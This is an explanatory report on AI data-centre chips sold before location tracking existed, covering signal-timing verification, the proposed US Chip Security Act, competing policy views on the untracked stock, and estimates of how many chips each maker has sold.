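# AI Chips Sold Before Tracking Existed

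## Why chips already sold cannot be located

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. These chips run in racks of servers, often thousands at a time, and a single one can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Governments are interested in them because an advanced AI model needs many of them, and because a chip, unlike an algorithm, is a physical object that is in only one place at a time.

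Usually only the owner of an AI chip knows where it is. Makers sold millions of AI chips before anyone could verify which chip was where after the sale. The untracked stock consists of all AI chips already sold that do not report a verified identity and location to anyone outside the owner's organisation. This is a much larger group than the lost or smuggled chips. It includes, for example, a chip in a well-run data centre in Virginia whose operator knows exactly which rack it is in, because outsiders must still rely on what the operator tells them.

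Chips differ greatly in speed, so counting units is a poor guide to computing power. The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one Nvidia H100. A chip with half the H100's peak rate counts as 0.5 H100e, so 10,000 of them equal 5,000 H100e. The measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter in practice, but it allows old and new models to be added together.

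### From the designer to the data centre

Most companies that design AI chips have other companies make them. Nvidia mainly uses TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies, data-centre operators, universities and governments, either directly or through distributors and resellers. The final buyer may run the servers in its own building or in rented space.

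Each company in the supply chain knows its own customer. Nvidia knows which server maker took a batch of chips, and the server maker knows where it shipped the finished server. The chipmaker loses track of the chips around the time of that delivery, because an ordinary sale does not require the buyer to report what happens next. The owner can move the server to another country, take the chips out, or sell everything to a reseller, who then sells it again. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trail through many companies and countries that an agency with very few resources has to follow.

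The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, has had a reason to track the most advanced AI chips since 2022, when the United States began to restrict their export to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that the controls were meant to keep a technological lead and to limit military uses of AI. Moving a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, which had been its owners' business, could now be an offence, but nobody was recording where servers were.

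Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that export rules forbid, usually after a lawful first sale. That makes it hard to catch, because the exporter's paperwork is in order. Smugglers often buy through shell companies in countries outside the controls and ship the chips onward. AI Frontiers, citing Bloomberg, describes a case in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

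Estimates of how many chips smugglers have diverted are therefore imprecise. AI Frontiers estimated about 100,000 for China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the assumptions. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of tracking, gives 140,000 for the same year. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Nvidia disputes that the problem is large, and in October 2026 it described the known diversion as negligible compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nobody can count the diverted chips to settle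 the dispute, and this is a good part of the case for location checks.

A government that cannot check individual chips also has only blunt tools. It can refuse shipments to whole countries, or it can ship and accept that some chips will be smuggled. The CAIS Action Fund argues that verification would let the United States sell more freely to countries it now distrusts. That seems right for smuggling, but verification does less about Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, because those chips may all be at their declared locations. This practice is behind the limits on shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that the Commerce Department announced on 17 November 2026, as The Standard reported.

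### How a chip could prove where it is

Location verification is any check that a chip is where it belongs, whether by signal timing, inspection or company statement. The technical methods depend on firmware and a secret key, both stored in the chip. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware, and the maker can replace it with an update. The secret key lets the chip produce an attestation, a signed statement that proves which chip it is and what firmware it runs. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can forge it. Attestation alone does not show where the chip is.

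The time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted server at a known address, called a "landmark", sends the chip a signed challenge containing a fresh random number. The chip's firmware signs the number with the secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's maximum distance in kilometres is half the round-trip time in milliseconds multiplied by 200. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 milliseconds, the signal had at most 4 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 800 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur rather than Singapore, but it could not be on the Chinese island of Hainan or anywhere farther away. Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there over fibre would take at least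 19 milliseconds. Even with a radio link at the full speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be only 1,200 kilometres.

An owner who wants to deceive the server can delay the chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. A chip whose reply is so late that it could be anywhere on the globe is an obvious candidate for inspection. To make the chip look nearer, the owner would have to copy its secret key onto a device close to the landmark. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key sits on the die itself and is very hard to remove without highly specialised tools. That difficulty would stop most resellers, though perhaps not a state.

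Greater precision is harder to get. Detours and congestion make real networks slower than the physical limit, so a verifier who wants a position instead of an outer bound has to assume a typical speed. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that an adversary with private, uncongested fibre could beat the assumed speed and appear closer than it is. The study gives an accuracy of between 10 and 1,000 kilometres depending on the method, while the CAIS Action Fund gives about 50 miles (80 kilometres). The smaller figures presumably depend on a nearby landmark. For a data centre 100 kilometres from the Chinese border, a server next door would need to receive the chip's reply within one millisecond to exclude China, and that limit includes the chip's processing time.

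Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips. A GPS device calculates and reports its own position, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can feed it a false one. GPS signals also often fail to penetrate data centre walls. A timing system needs no antenna, and IAPS estimated that setting up a software-only version and running it for several years would probably cost under $1 million. This covers only showing that chips are not in forbidden countries. Finding a chip that could be anywhere is harder, and the study leaves several parts of that problem open.

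A timing check does not automatically work on chips already sold, because it depends on several conditions. The chip needs a network connection and firmware that answers the challenge, and its owner has to allow the exchange. Somebody must also keep a register of which key belongs to which chip and where that chip should be. Many chips now in use may meet some of these conditions, since the CAIS Action Fund points out that modern GPUs already support attestation. For most of them, nobody arranged the rest when they were sold.

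IAPS compares attestation with the identity number that every mobile phone transmits when it joins a network, which lets operators block stolen handsets. The comparison fails here because a phone is of little use without a network, whereas an AI chip can train models in a sealed data centre for years without connecting to its maker. A location check therefore cannot find a chip against its owner's will, though it lets an honest owner prove a claim about where the chip is. A missing report is a reason to investigate only if the chip came with a reporting requirement, since chips without one normally send no reports.

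### The Chip Security Act

A tracking mandate is a legal requirement for location verification or inventory monitoring of a defined class of AI chips. The Chip Security Act is the proposed mandate that has come closest to becoming US law. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Chip Security Act*.

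The bill then advanced as an attachment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. By November 2026 the Senate's version of that law included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On Thursday 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it, after House and Senate leaders had given theirs. Eastland, who reported this for Bloomberg from unnamed people familiar with the talks, adds that the bill changed only minimally and that the defence law has passed every year for half a century. As of 4 December, both chambers had yet to vote on the package and the president had yet to sign it.

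The industry's main objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and former physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical talks that the company could comply. Foster said they put nothing in writing, according to Infobae, and Nvidia did not comment, so the only source for the claim is Foster, who has a stake in the bill. Nvidia later announced, on 30 November, that it would require some cloud providers abroad to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

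Congress had not released the final wording by 4 December. Until it does, the best guide is the version Huizenga (2026) offered for the House defence bill on 28 June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It covers chips and computers under the export-control classifications 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, and related and equivalent items, if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It does not cover ordinary central processors or network switches.

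For these products, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism", which is a much broader term than it sounds. Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site would count, as would timing checks against a landmark server and any other method the department finds convincing. Periodic statements that all chips are accounted for would also count, if they come from a company that is headquartered in the US or that the department considers reliable, and that keeps continuous control of the chips through repair and disposal. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", which is confusing because the signer is a manager rather than a chip.

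MIT Technology Review judged the signal method the hardest to evade, and CSET found it the cheapest too, according to Infobae. The department could still choose inspections instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a short critique by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner with something to hide could move it before the auditors arrive. The objection is fair, but the department could address it with a rule requiring unannounced inspections.

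The bill's deadlines have also become later and its requirements weaker. The original *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. An August 2025 draft (US House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year, and the June 2026 amendment keeps that period, so if the law were signed in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027. Better mechanisms could take until about the end of 2030, and the department would be free not to require them. The committee text that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location a mechanism fails to confirm, but by June the wording was that the rule "may include" one. The department could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

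The June amendment says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Supporters overstate this provision, and the CAIS Action Fund writes that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The wording limits only what the new law would require, and a separate clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The bill has still moved away from disabling chips. The 2025 version would have had officials study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, and the 2026 amendment drops that item. A diverted chip would keep working after its discovery. Infobae reports that Foster intends to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027, which would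 change this.

### Chips already abroad and chips at home

Under Huizenga's June amendment, the duty applies to a covered product "that is exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred" to or within a foreign country. No clause explicitly covers or exempts chips that left the United States before the rule takes effect. On the ordinary reading, an H100 that a company in Malaysia bought in 2024 and still runs in the same place would need no mechanism, because it is not being exported, reexported, or transferred again.

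A lawful resale after the deadline could still bring a 2024 chip under the duty, because export law treats a change of user within the same foreign country as an in-country transfer and shipment to another country as a re-export. Since audits count as a mechanism, the chip might comply without new firmware. The earlier bill required the mechanism "before" export, but the amendment drops that word from its main requirement. The change may simply make room for audits, which can take place only after delivery. It does leave the Commerce Department some latitude over older chips, and the department would have to settle how much in its final rule.

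The department would also gain a power that suits chips already sold better than the duty does. It could verify the ownership and location of any covered product that "has been exported", and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. It would not have to do either, though Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory. The accompanying power to demand information from sellers and distributors refers to products "being exported", so for a sale completed years ago the department might have to rely on its existing authority and any surviving invoices.

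The scheme does not cover chips inside the United States, whether new or old. The June amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to apply the requirements to covered products in the country. An American data centre could buy new chips in 2028 and run them for their whole working life without ever having to report their location. The requirements would apply only if the chips left the country, and a smuggler who bought them second-hand would be unlikely to declare the shipment.

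## Four views on what to do about the existing stock

The Chip Security Act would not apply to most chips already in service. Researchers, companies and campaigners disagree about whether that matters and what else to do. Most have argued more about the bill or a future treaty than about old chips, so their views on old chips have to be partly inferred.

### Track new chips and let the old share shrink

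The bill's supporters in Congress talk mostly about chips that haven't shipped yet. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States" to show which country it goes to. Senator Tom Cotton's office concedes that "no tool is foolproof" but presents location verification as a modern answer to smugglers' concealment methods.

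They imply an argument for this without stating it. AI chips become faster with each generation, and makers sell more of them each year, so a rule on new sales would cover most computing power within a few years even if the old chips stayed untracked. If a data centre with 1,000 untracked H100s bought 1,000 tracked chips that were three times as fast, half its chips would be tracked, but they would supply three quarters of its computing power.

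The same reasoning works for the world as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million H100e of chips when a rule takes effect, all untracked, and that the total doubles every year. If no old chips retired, the untracked share would be 50 per cent after one year, 25 per cent after two and 12.5 per cent after three. Retirement would bring it down faster. If the total grows by a factor *g* each year and a fraction *r* of the remaining old computing power retires each year, the untracked share after *t* years is ((1 − *r*)/*g*)^*t*.

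That formula assumes that the rule covers every new chip, but the bill does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. If half of the new computing power stayed there, the covered share (the fraction of all working AI computing power on tracked chips) would be about 44 per cent after three years instead of 87.5. The example also keeps the old stock at 10 million H100e throughout, so only its share shrinks. That is enough for someone concerned with the balance of computing power between countries, but perhaps not for someone worried about what a hidden cluster could do.

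Starting with new chips also has practical advantages. A maker has far more influence over a buyer before the sale than after it. A customer who wants next year's chips will probably accept a location check as a condition, while the owner of an H100 bought in 2023 has little to gain from one. Smugglers also seem to want the newest models, which a rule on new sales would cover. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that in 2025 Nvidia's B200 was the chip most in demand on China's black market, and that some distributors were preparing to sell its successor, the B300, before it was available.

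Some policy papers lean toward the same view. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would begin with unique identity numbers and a registry for state-of-the-art chips, later require security features on them, and finally withhold them from countries outside the agreement. Each phase covers the most advanced chips of its time, and older chips matter less and less.

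Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that a mechanism for metering computation on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Metering is much more ambitious than a location check, but a location check would face the same kind of wait to spread, since a mechanism built into new chips reaches the world's stock only as those chips outnumber or replace the old ones. Ansari also gives a warning that applies to both mechanisms. Rules on hardware are workable because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that concentration may not last much longer than the wait.

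### Update the chips already sold

A government would not need to wait if chips already in use could run an identity or location check as software. *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a Washington think tank, makes the clearest case for retrofitting chips with such a check after their sale. Nvidia has acknowledged that its GPUs, the type of AI chip it makes, can collect and transmit the data needed to verify location. The foundation infers that a standard firmware update could add the check, in which case Nvidia could "in principle" locate chips it had already exported.

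The foundation's main evidence is a prototype. A small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software and used it to locate an H100 by signal timing. The H100 is one of the models that Nvidia sold in large numbers without any tracking, so the prototype supports the first step of the foundation's argument, that a willing owner can make such a chip report its location.

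The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar case. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* points to built-in attestation and to the temperature and power data that chips already send. The Fund writes elsewhere that adding location to this data "requires minimal technical change". Representative Foster told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and the independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster later reported a private assurance from Nvidia, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes as "yeah, of course we can do this". That assurance concerned the bill as a whole, so it is weak evidence about old chips in particular.

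Supporters of a retrofit also say that it would be cheap. IAPS estimated the cost at under $1 million and suggested that chip designers start with the chips at greatest risk of diversion. Transformer reports a second IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless verifiers use existing servers, as the H100 prototype did with Google's cloud service. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 chips at $30,000 each. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a longer CSET study of the options, however, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

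Nobody in this camp claims that software is impossible to fool. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that tamper-proof hardware would be harder to deceive, but says it would probably need considerable research first. In the meantime, a smuggler with a large data centre would have to keep faking the locations of many thousands of chips to fool the software. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, apply a similar standard, judging a check useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some people still evade it. They rate timing checks as highly effective and not invasive, and say they could be in place within about a year.

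That standard may be too low when the adversary is a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 appears to have protection against reinstalling older firmware, which could otherwise let an owner remove a location check. The paper says this protection is probably not secure enough for a treaty, so governments could need new chips after all. A simpler problem is that someone who bought smuggled H100s has good reason to refuse the update.

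### Count and declare the old chips

Export controls try to keep chips out of certain countries, but writers on international agreements are concerned with treaties to limit AI development, which would have to bind countries that own their chips lawfully, including the United States. A government could sign such a treaty, keep its known data centres within the agreed limits, and train a forbidden model on chips that inspectors didn't know about. Even old chips would suffice if there were enough of them.

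These writers therefore want a declaration, an owner's formal report of the number, types and locations of its chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) works through a hypothetical agreement of this kind. States would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of their cutting-edge AI chips. They could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between these places for a limited time. Inspectors would then verify that few such chips were in use at undeclared sites and that few of the declared ones lacked required design features.

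"Not many" allows for some missing chips, but inspectors can judge how many are missing only if they have a reliable total. If states declare 10 million chips and production records show 10.1 million, inspectors know to look for 100,000. But if the production figure could be wrong by a million either way, they couldn't tell a hidden stock of 100,000 from a bookkeeping error. None of the treaty papers explicitly states that a limit is worthless while an unknown stock exists, but their verification goals imply something close to it.

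*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty clauses. Parties would have 120 days to locate and inventory the chip clusters the treaty covers and consolidate them into monitored facilities. They would also have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within their own borders. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the treaty's monitoring body had arranged to certify their destruction, presumably to stop states from writing off good chips as scrap and running them elsewhere.

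Treaty writers also answer the argument that the old share will shrink. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that dangerous AI work may need less computing power over time as methods improve, so monitors would have to watch more of the world's chips. If a dangerous project needs 80,000 H100e today and the requirement halves every year, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would be large enough after three years without any added chips, even though its share of the world's computing power would have fallen sharply.

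An inventory would also help ordinary export enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can't confirm that the right chips are at a site without a record of which chips should be there. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips a company has received over the years, and it may since have sold or moved some. IAPS likewise recommends combining timing checks with a central chip registry.

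### Put the effort elsewhere

Opponents of a tracking mandate mostly accept that smuggling happens, but they would rather spend money and attention on buyers, resellers and investigators. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), released in March, the Semiconductor Industry Association's chief executive, John Neuffer, said the association could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also said that hasty legislation could damage trust in American chips around the world. The feasibility objection applies to on-chip mechanisms, but the June amendment would also accept audits, which are neither new nor on the chip.

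The association and other trade bodies had made a fuller case in a letter to Congress in July 2025. They wanted a thorough technical review before any mandate, and proof that the technology worked on a global scale. The CAIS Action Fund called the demand for proof a "Catch-22", because only wide deployment could provide it. The trade bodies' practical points are harder to dismiss. Any scheme that covered older hardware would have to deal with tens of millions of chips and servers, some of them in data centres with intermittent or no internet access.

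Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, doubts that knowing a chip's location would be much use. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. Hoefer also fears that a tracking system would become a target for attack and could expose the sites of sensitive data centres. He expects honest American companies to bear the costs of compliance while smugglers carry on behind shell companies and complicated financing. Some of his technical objections, such as the ease of routing signals through proxy networks, are weaker against timing checks, because a detour makes a chip look farther away, but the Singapore objection applies whatever technology is used.

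Hoefer wants Congress to focus on who buys chips, how they use them and whether they are likely to resell or transfer them. That means better vetting of customers, closer supervision of resellers, more monitoring of cloud services, and diplomacy with the countries smugglers ship through. He does not discuss chips already sold, but several of these measures would cover them, since a government can investigate the owner of a 2023 chip as easily as the buyer of a new one.

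Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, is more worried about sales. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free" and that this would tempt some American allies. He thinks the bill's mention of methods for verifying workloads (what a customer is running on the chips) would probably make this worse. He would give BIS more staff and money instead. Avellar and Grunewald agree that BIS is short of resources, but they think even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would not be enough. They favour methods that put more of the work on private companies.

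Nvidia has questioned the size of the problem. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion in recent court cases was less than half of one per cent, "a drop in the bucket compared to the ocean of domestic compute". By this reasoning, finding every smuggled chip would hardly change what China can do. Nvidia has also argued that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

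Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found, and a small fraction of a large stock can still be many chips. Nvidia says that tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries, and half of one per cent of 20 million is 100,000. "Domestic compute" is also ambiguous, because it could mean chips made by Chinese companies or all the chips now in China. The CAIS Action Fund claims that China gets over 90 per cent of its AI computing capacity from the West. If so, chips made by Chinese companies provide less than 10 per cent of that capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since partly shifted his position. Gulf News' *Nvidia scandal* reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "regretfully" he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

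### Holders of more than one view

The four views are compatible, and several people hold two or three of them. The Foundation for American Innovation, the CAIS Action Fund and Foster, a co-sponsor, all support the bill, which starts with new exports, and also argue that existing chips have most of what a check needs. They would welcome a retrofit but think the mandate is worth having without one.

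IAPS has the broadest position. It favours software checks and a registry. In a paper with Avellar, IAPS researcher Grunewald also proposes inspections, document checks and stricter vetting of customers. The two suggest that export controls could serve as a trial for verifying later AI agreements. Hoefer rejects the timing checks at the centre of the paper but would like many of its other proposals.

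CSET's position is hard to classify. Its study recommends timing checks through a centralised system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, because this should scale better than inspections alone as the number of chips grows. A single body would record where each chip should be, even after a resale, which is close to a registry. But the study also says location verification has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and it recommends starting with a trial period in which companies choose their own methods.

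Nvidia's position has changed most. It used to side with the opponents, but it now plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some cloud providers abroad. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 deployed data-centre GPUs. If the new requirement extends to chips that these companies already own, Nvidia will be retrofitting them by contract, without an act of Congress.

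### What would favour each view

Some of the disagreement is about aims. For example, a location check that only deters smugglers may be enough for export control but not for a treaty. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

The size of the old stock matters mainly relative to future sales. If a year or two of new sales would far exceed it, tracking only new chips looks sensible. If it equals many years of sales, updates or declarations would be more urgent. Ownership also matters, because a few large cloud companies could declare or update most of the chips quickly, while thousands of small owners would leave more of the work to investigators.

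A retrofit works only if the chips can run a secure check and their owners install it. If both hold, updating is the quickest way to cover old chips. If the chips can run the check but owners refuse to install it, there is a stronger case for making the update a condition of warranties, repairs or new purchases, or else for ordinary enforcement. If the chips cannot run a secure check, governments are left with declarations and inspections for old chips and better hardware for new ones.

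Quick retirement would strengthen the case for waiting, because every scrapped chip reduces the untracked stock. Long service lives and a busy second-hand market would strengthen the other views. A rule on exports will soon cover a large share of computing power if most new chips go abroad, but the share will remain low if most stay in the United States. Low coverage is tolerable for a policy against smuggling but a serious defect for verifying a treaty.

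The choice also depends on what old chips can do. Tracking new chips will be enough if the most dangerous or valuable AI systems always need the latest hardware, because the old stock will lose importance. But if better methods let old chips support those systems, an untracked cluster could become more dangerous with age, which would strengthen the arguments for declaring or updating old chips.

Declarations would be most useful if nearly all lawful owners made them, because investigators could then concentrate on the undeclared chips. If honest owners stayed silent because they feared penalties or exposing business secrets, a missing declaration would be weak evidence of wrongdoing. Governments would then have to rely on informants, sales records and searches, and the people who want more money for BIS would have the better case.

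The last question is how China gets its computing power. *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, ChinaTalk's interview with two former White House officials about the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, includes the newsletter's own estimate that China rents two fifths of it through the cloud. Location checks do little about rented chips, so the larger the rented share, the stronger Hoefer's case for monitoring customers. But the new rule is meant to restrict these rentals, and one of the officials, Chris McGuire, warns that closing some loopholes makes others more important. If Chinese companies can no longer rent the chips they want, they will have more reason to smuggle them, and knowing where chips are will be more useful.

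## How many untracked chips there are and who holds them

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so the number of untracked chips has to be estimated from sales. This works well enough for now because nearly every AI chip sold so far is untracked. The main makers had sold nearly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, which is about 0.5% of that total even if all of them count as tracked.

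The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the growth of AI. They are based on company accounts, press reports and analysts' guesses about prices, and some parts are much more reliable than others.

### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from "Compute" revenue, a line in Nvidia's accounts that covers AI chips and the servers around them but not networking equipment. Epoch deducts a few per cent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors about each product, then divides each model's revenue by an average price to estimate the number sold.

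In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, its newest generation at the time. Epoch puts that at about a third of the total, which makes the total about $33 billion. The H20, a heavily slowed version of the H100 for the Chinese market, brought in about 13 per cent, or $4.3 billion. The remaining $17.7 billion came from the H100 and the H200, which is an H100 with more memory. Epoch's average prices were about $37,000 for a Blackwell chip, $12,200 for an H20 and $28,200 for an H100 or H200. Dividing revenue by price gives about 297,000 Blackwells, 350,000 H20s and 630,000 H100s and H200s.

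Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each one over two calendar quarters. Of the 91 days in this quarter, 65 fell in 2024, which puts about 212,000 of the Blackwells in the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch's published figure is 201,198, with a 90 per cent range from about 172,000 to 235,000. The deduction for software and cloud services accounts for part of the difference between the two figures.

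The average price is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch's price range for an H100 or H200 in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, so the same $17.7 billion could mean anywhere from 553,000 to 708,000 chips. Prices in press reports vary even more. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. One estimate found that an eight-chip H100 server cost 38 per cent more than its chips alone. Epoch widened its price ranges to allow for this.

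Less data is available for other makers. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in 2024, and Epoch attributes $7 billion to $7.5 billion of that to Google after removing networking products and sales to Meta. Epoch then estimates a price per TPU by adding up the cost of silicon, memory and packaging and assuming a profit margin for Broadcom. The figures for AMD also come from revenue and prices, but AMD rarely reports its AI chips separately from its ordinary server processors. The figures for Huawei come from outside analysts, and those for Amazon now rest mainly on a single company statement.

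### What Nvidia has disclosed

Jensen Huang gave shipment figures in late 2025 that serve as a public check. He said that by October Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China in both cases. Small print on his slide indicated that he counted each die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, as a GPU. A Blackwell chip has two dies joined in one package, so on the usual count Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwells. The NVL72, the rack in which Nvidia sells most Blackwells, holds 72 chips on the usual count and 144 on Huang's.

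A Blackwell chip equals about 2.53 H100e, so multiplying that by 6 million would give 15.2 million H100e, twice the correct 7.6 million. A law requiring owners to declare their "GPUs" would have to define the term.

Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period, a total of 6.84 million chips compared with Nvidia's 7 million. But Epoch's Hopper figure partly depends on Nvidia's disclosure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch found in January that its code had used higher Nvidia prices than intended. Correcting the error pushed the H100 and H200 count above Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions a little, which brought the count almost back to where it had started. The Blackwell estimate is a better test of the model, and it is 15 per cent below Nvidia's figure.

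That shortfall is about 460,000 chips, roughly as many as smugglers diverted in 2024 and 2025, according to the estimate CSET cites. Investigators therefore can't work out how many chips were smuggled by subtracting known chips from estimated sales, because the error in the sales estimate is as large as the number smuggled. Nvidia could calculate this much more accurately because it knows how many chips it shipped.

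Epoch counts about 9.5 million of Nvidia's main AI chips from 2022 to October 2025, including the Chinese versions. Nvidia recently claimed to have tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's count. Nvidia's figure probably includes smaller cards, sales in 2026, dies counted separately, or some mix of these.

### Chips and computing power by generation

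In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). At full load, those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice New York City's average consumption, not counting cooling and other equipment. A later version of Epoch AI's methodology gives about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them that year.

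The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from late January 2026. Nvidia's figures cover 2022 to October 2025, Google's cover late 2022 to early November 2025, and AMD's cover January 2024 to September 2025. Amazon's and Huawei's cover 2024 and 2025. The only exception is Amazon's Trainium2, for which the table uses Epoch's later figure of 1.4 million chips. The count for Amazon's older chips is the top of Epoch's range of 200,000 to 1 million.

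| Chips | Units sold (millions) | H100e per chip | Computing power (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 4.42 | 1.00 | 4.42 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 | 2.53 | 6.41 |
| Google TPU v4 and v5 | 3.32 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Google TPU v6e and v7 | 2.34 | 0.98 | 2.29 |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
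| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Total | 19.58 | 0.89 | 17.34 |

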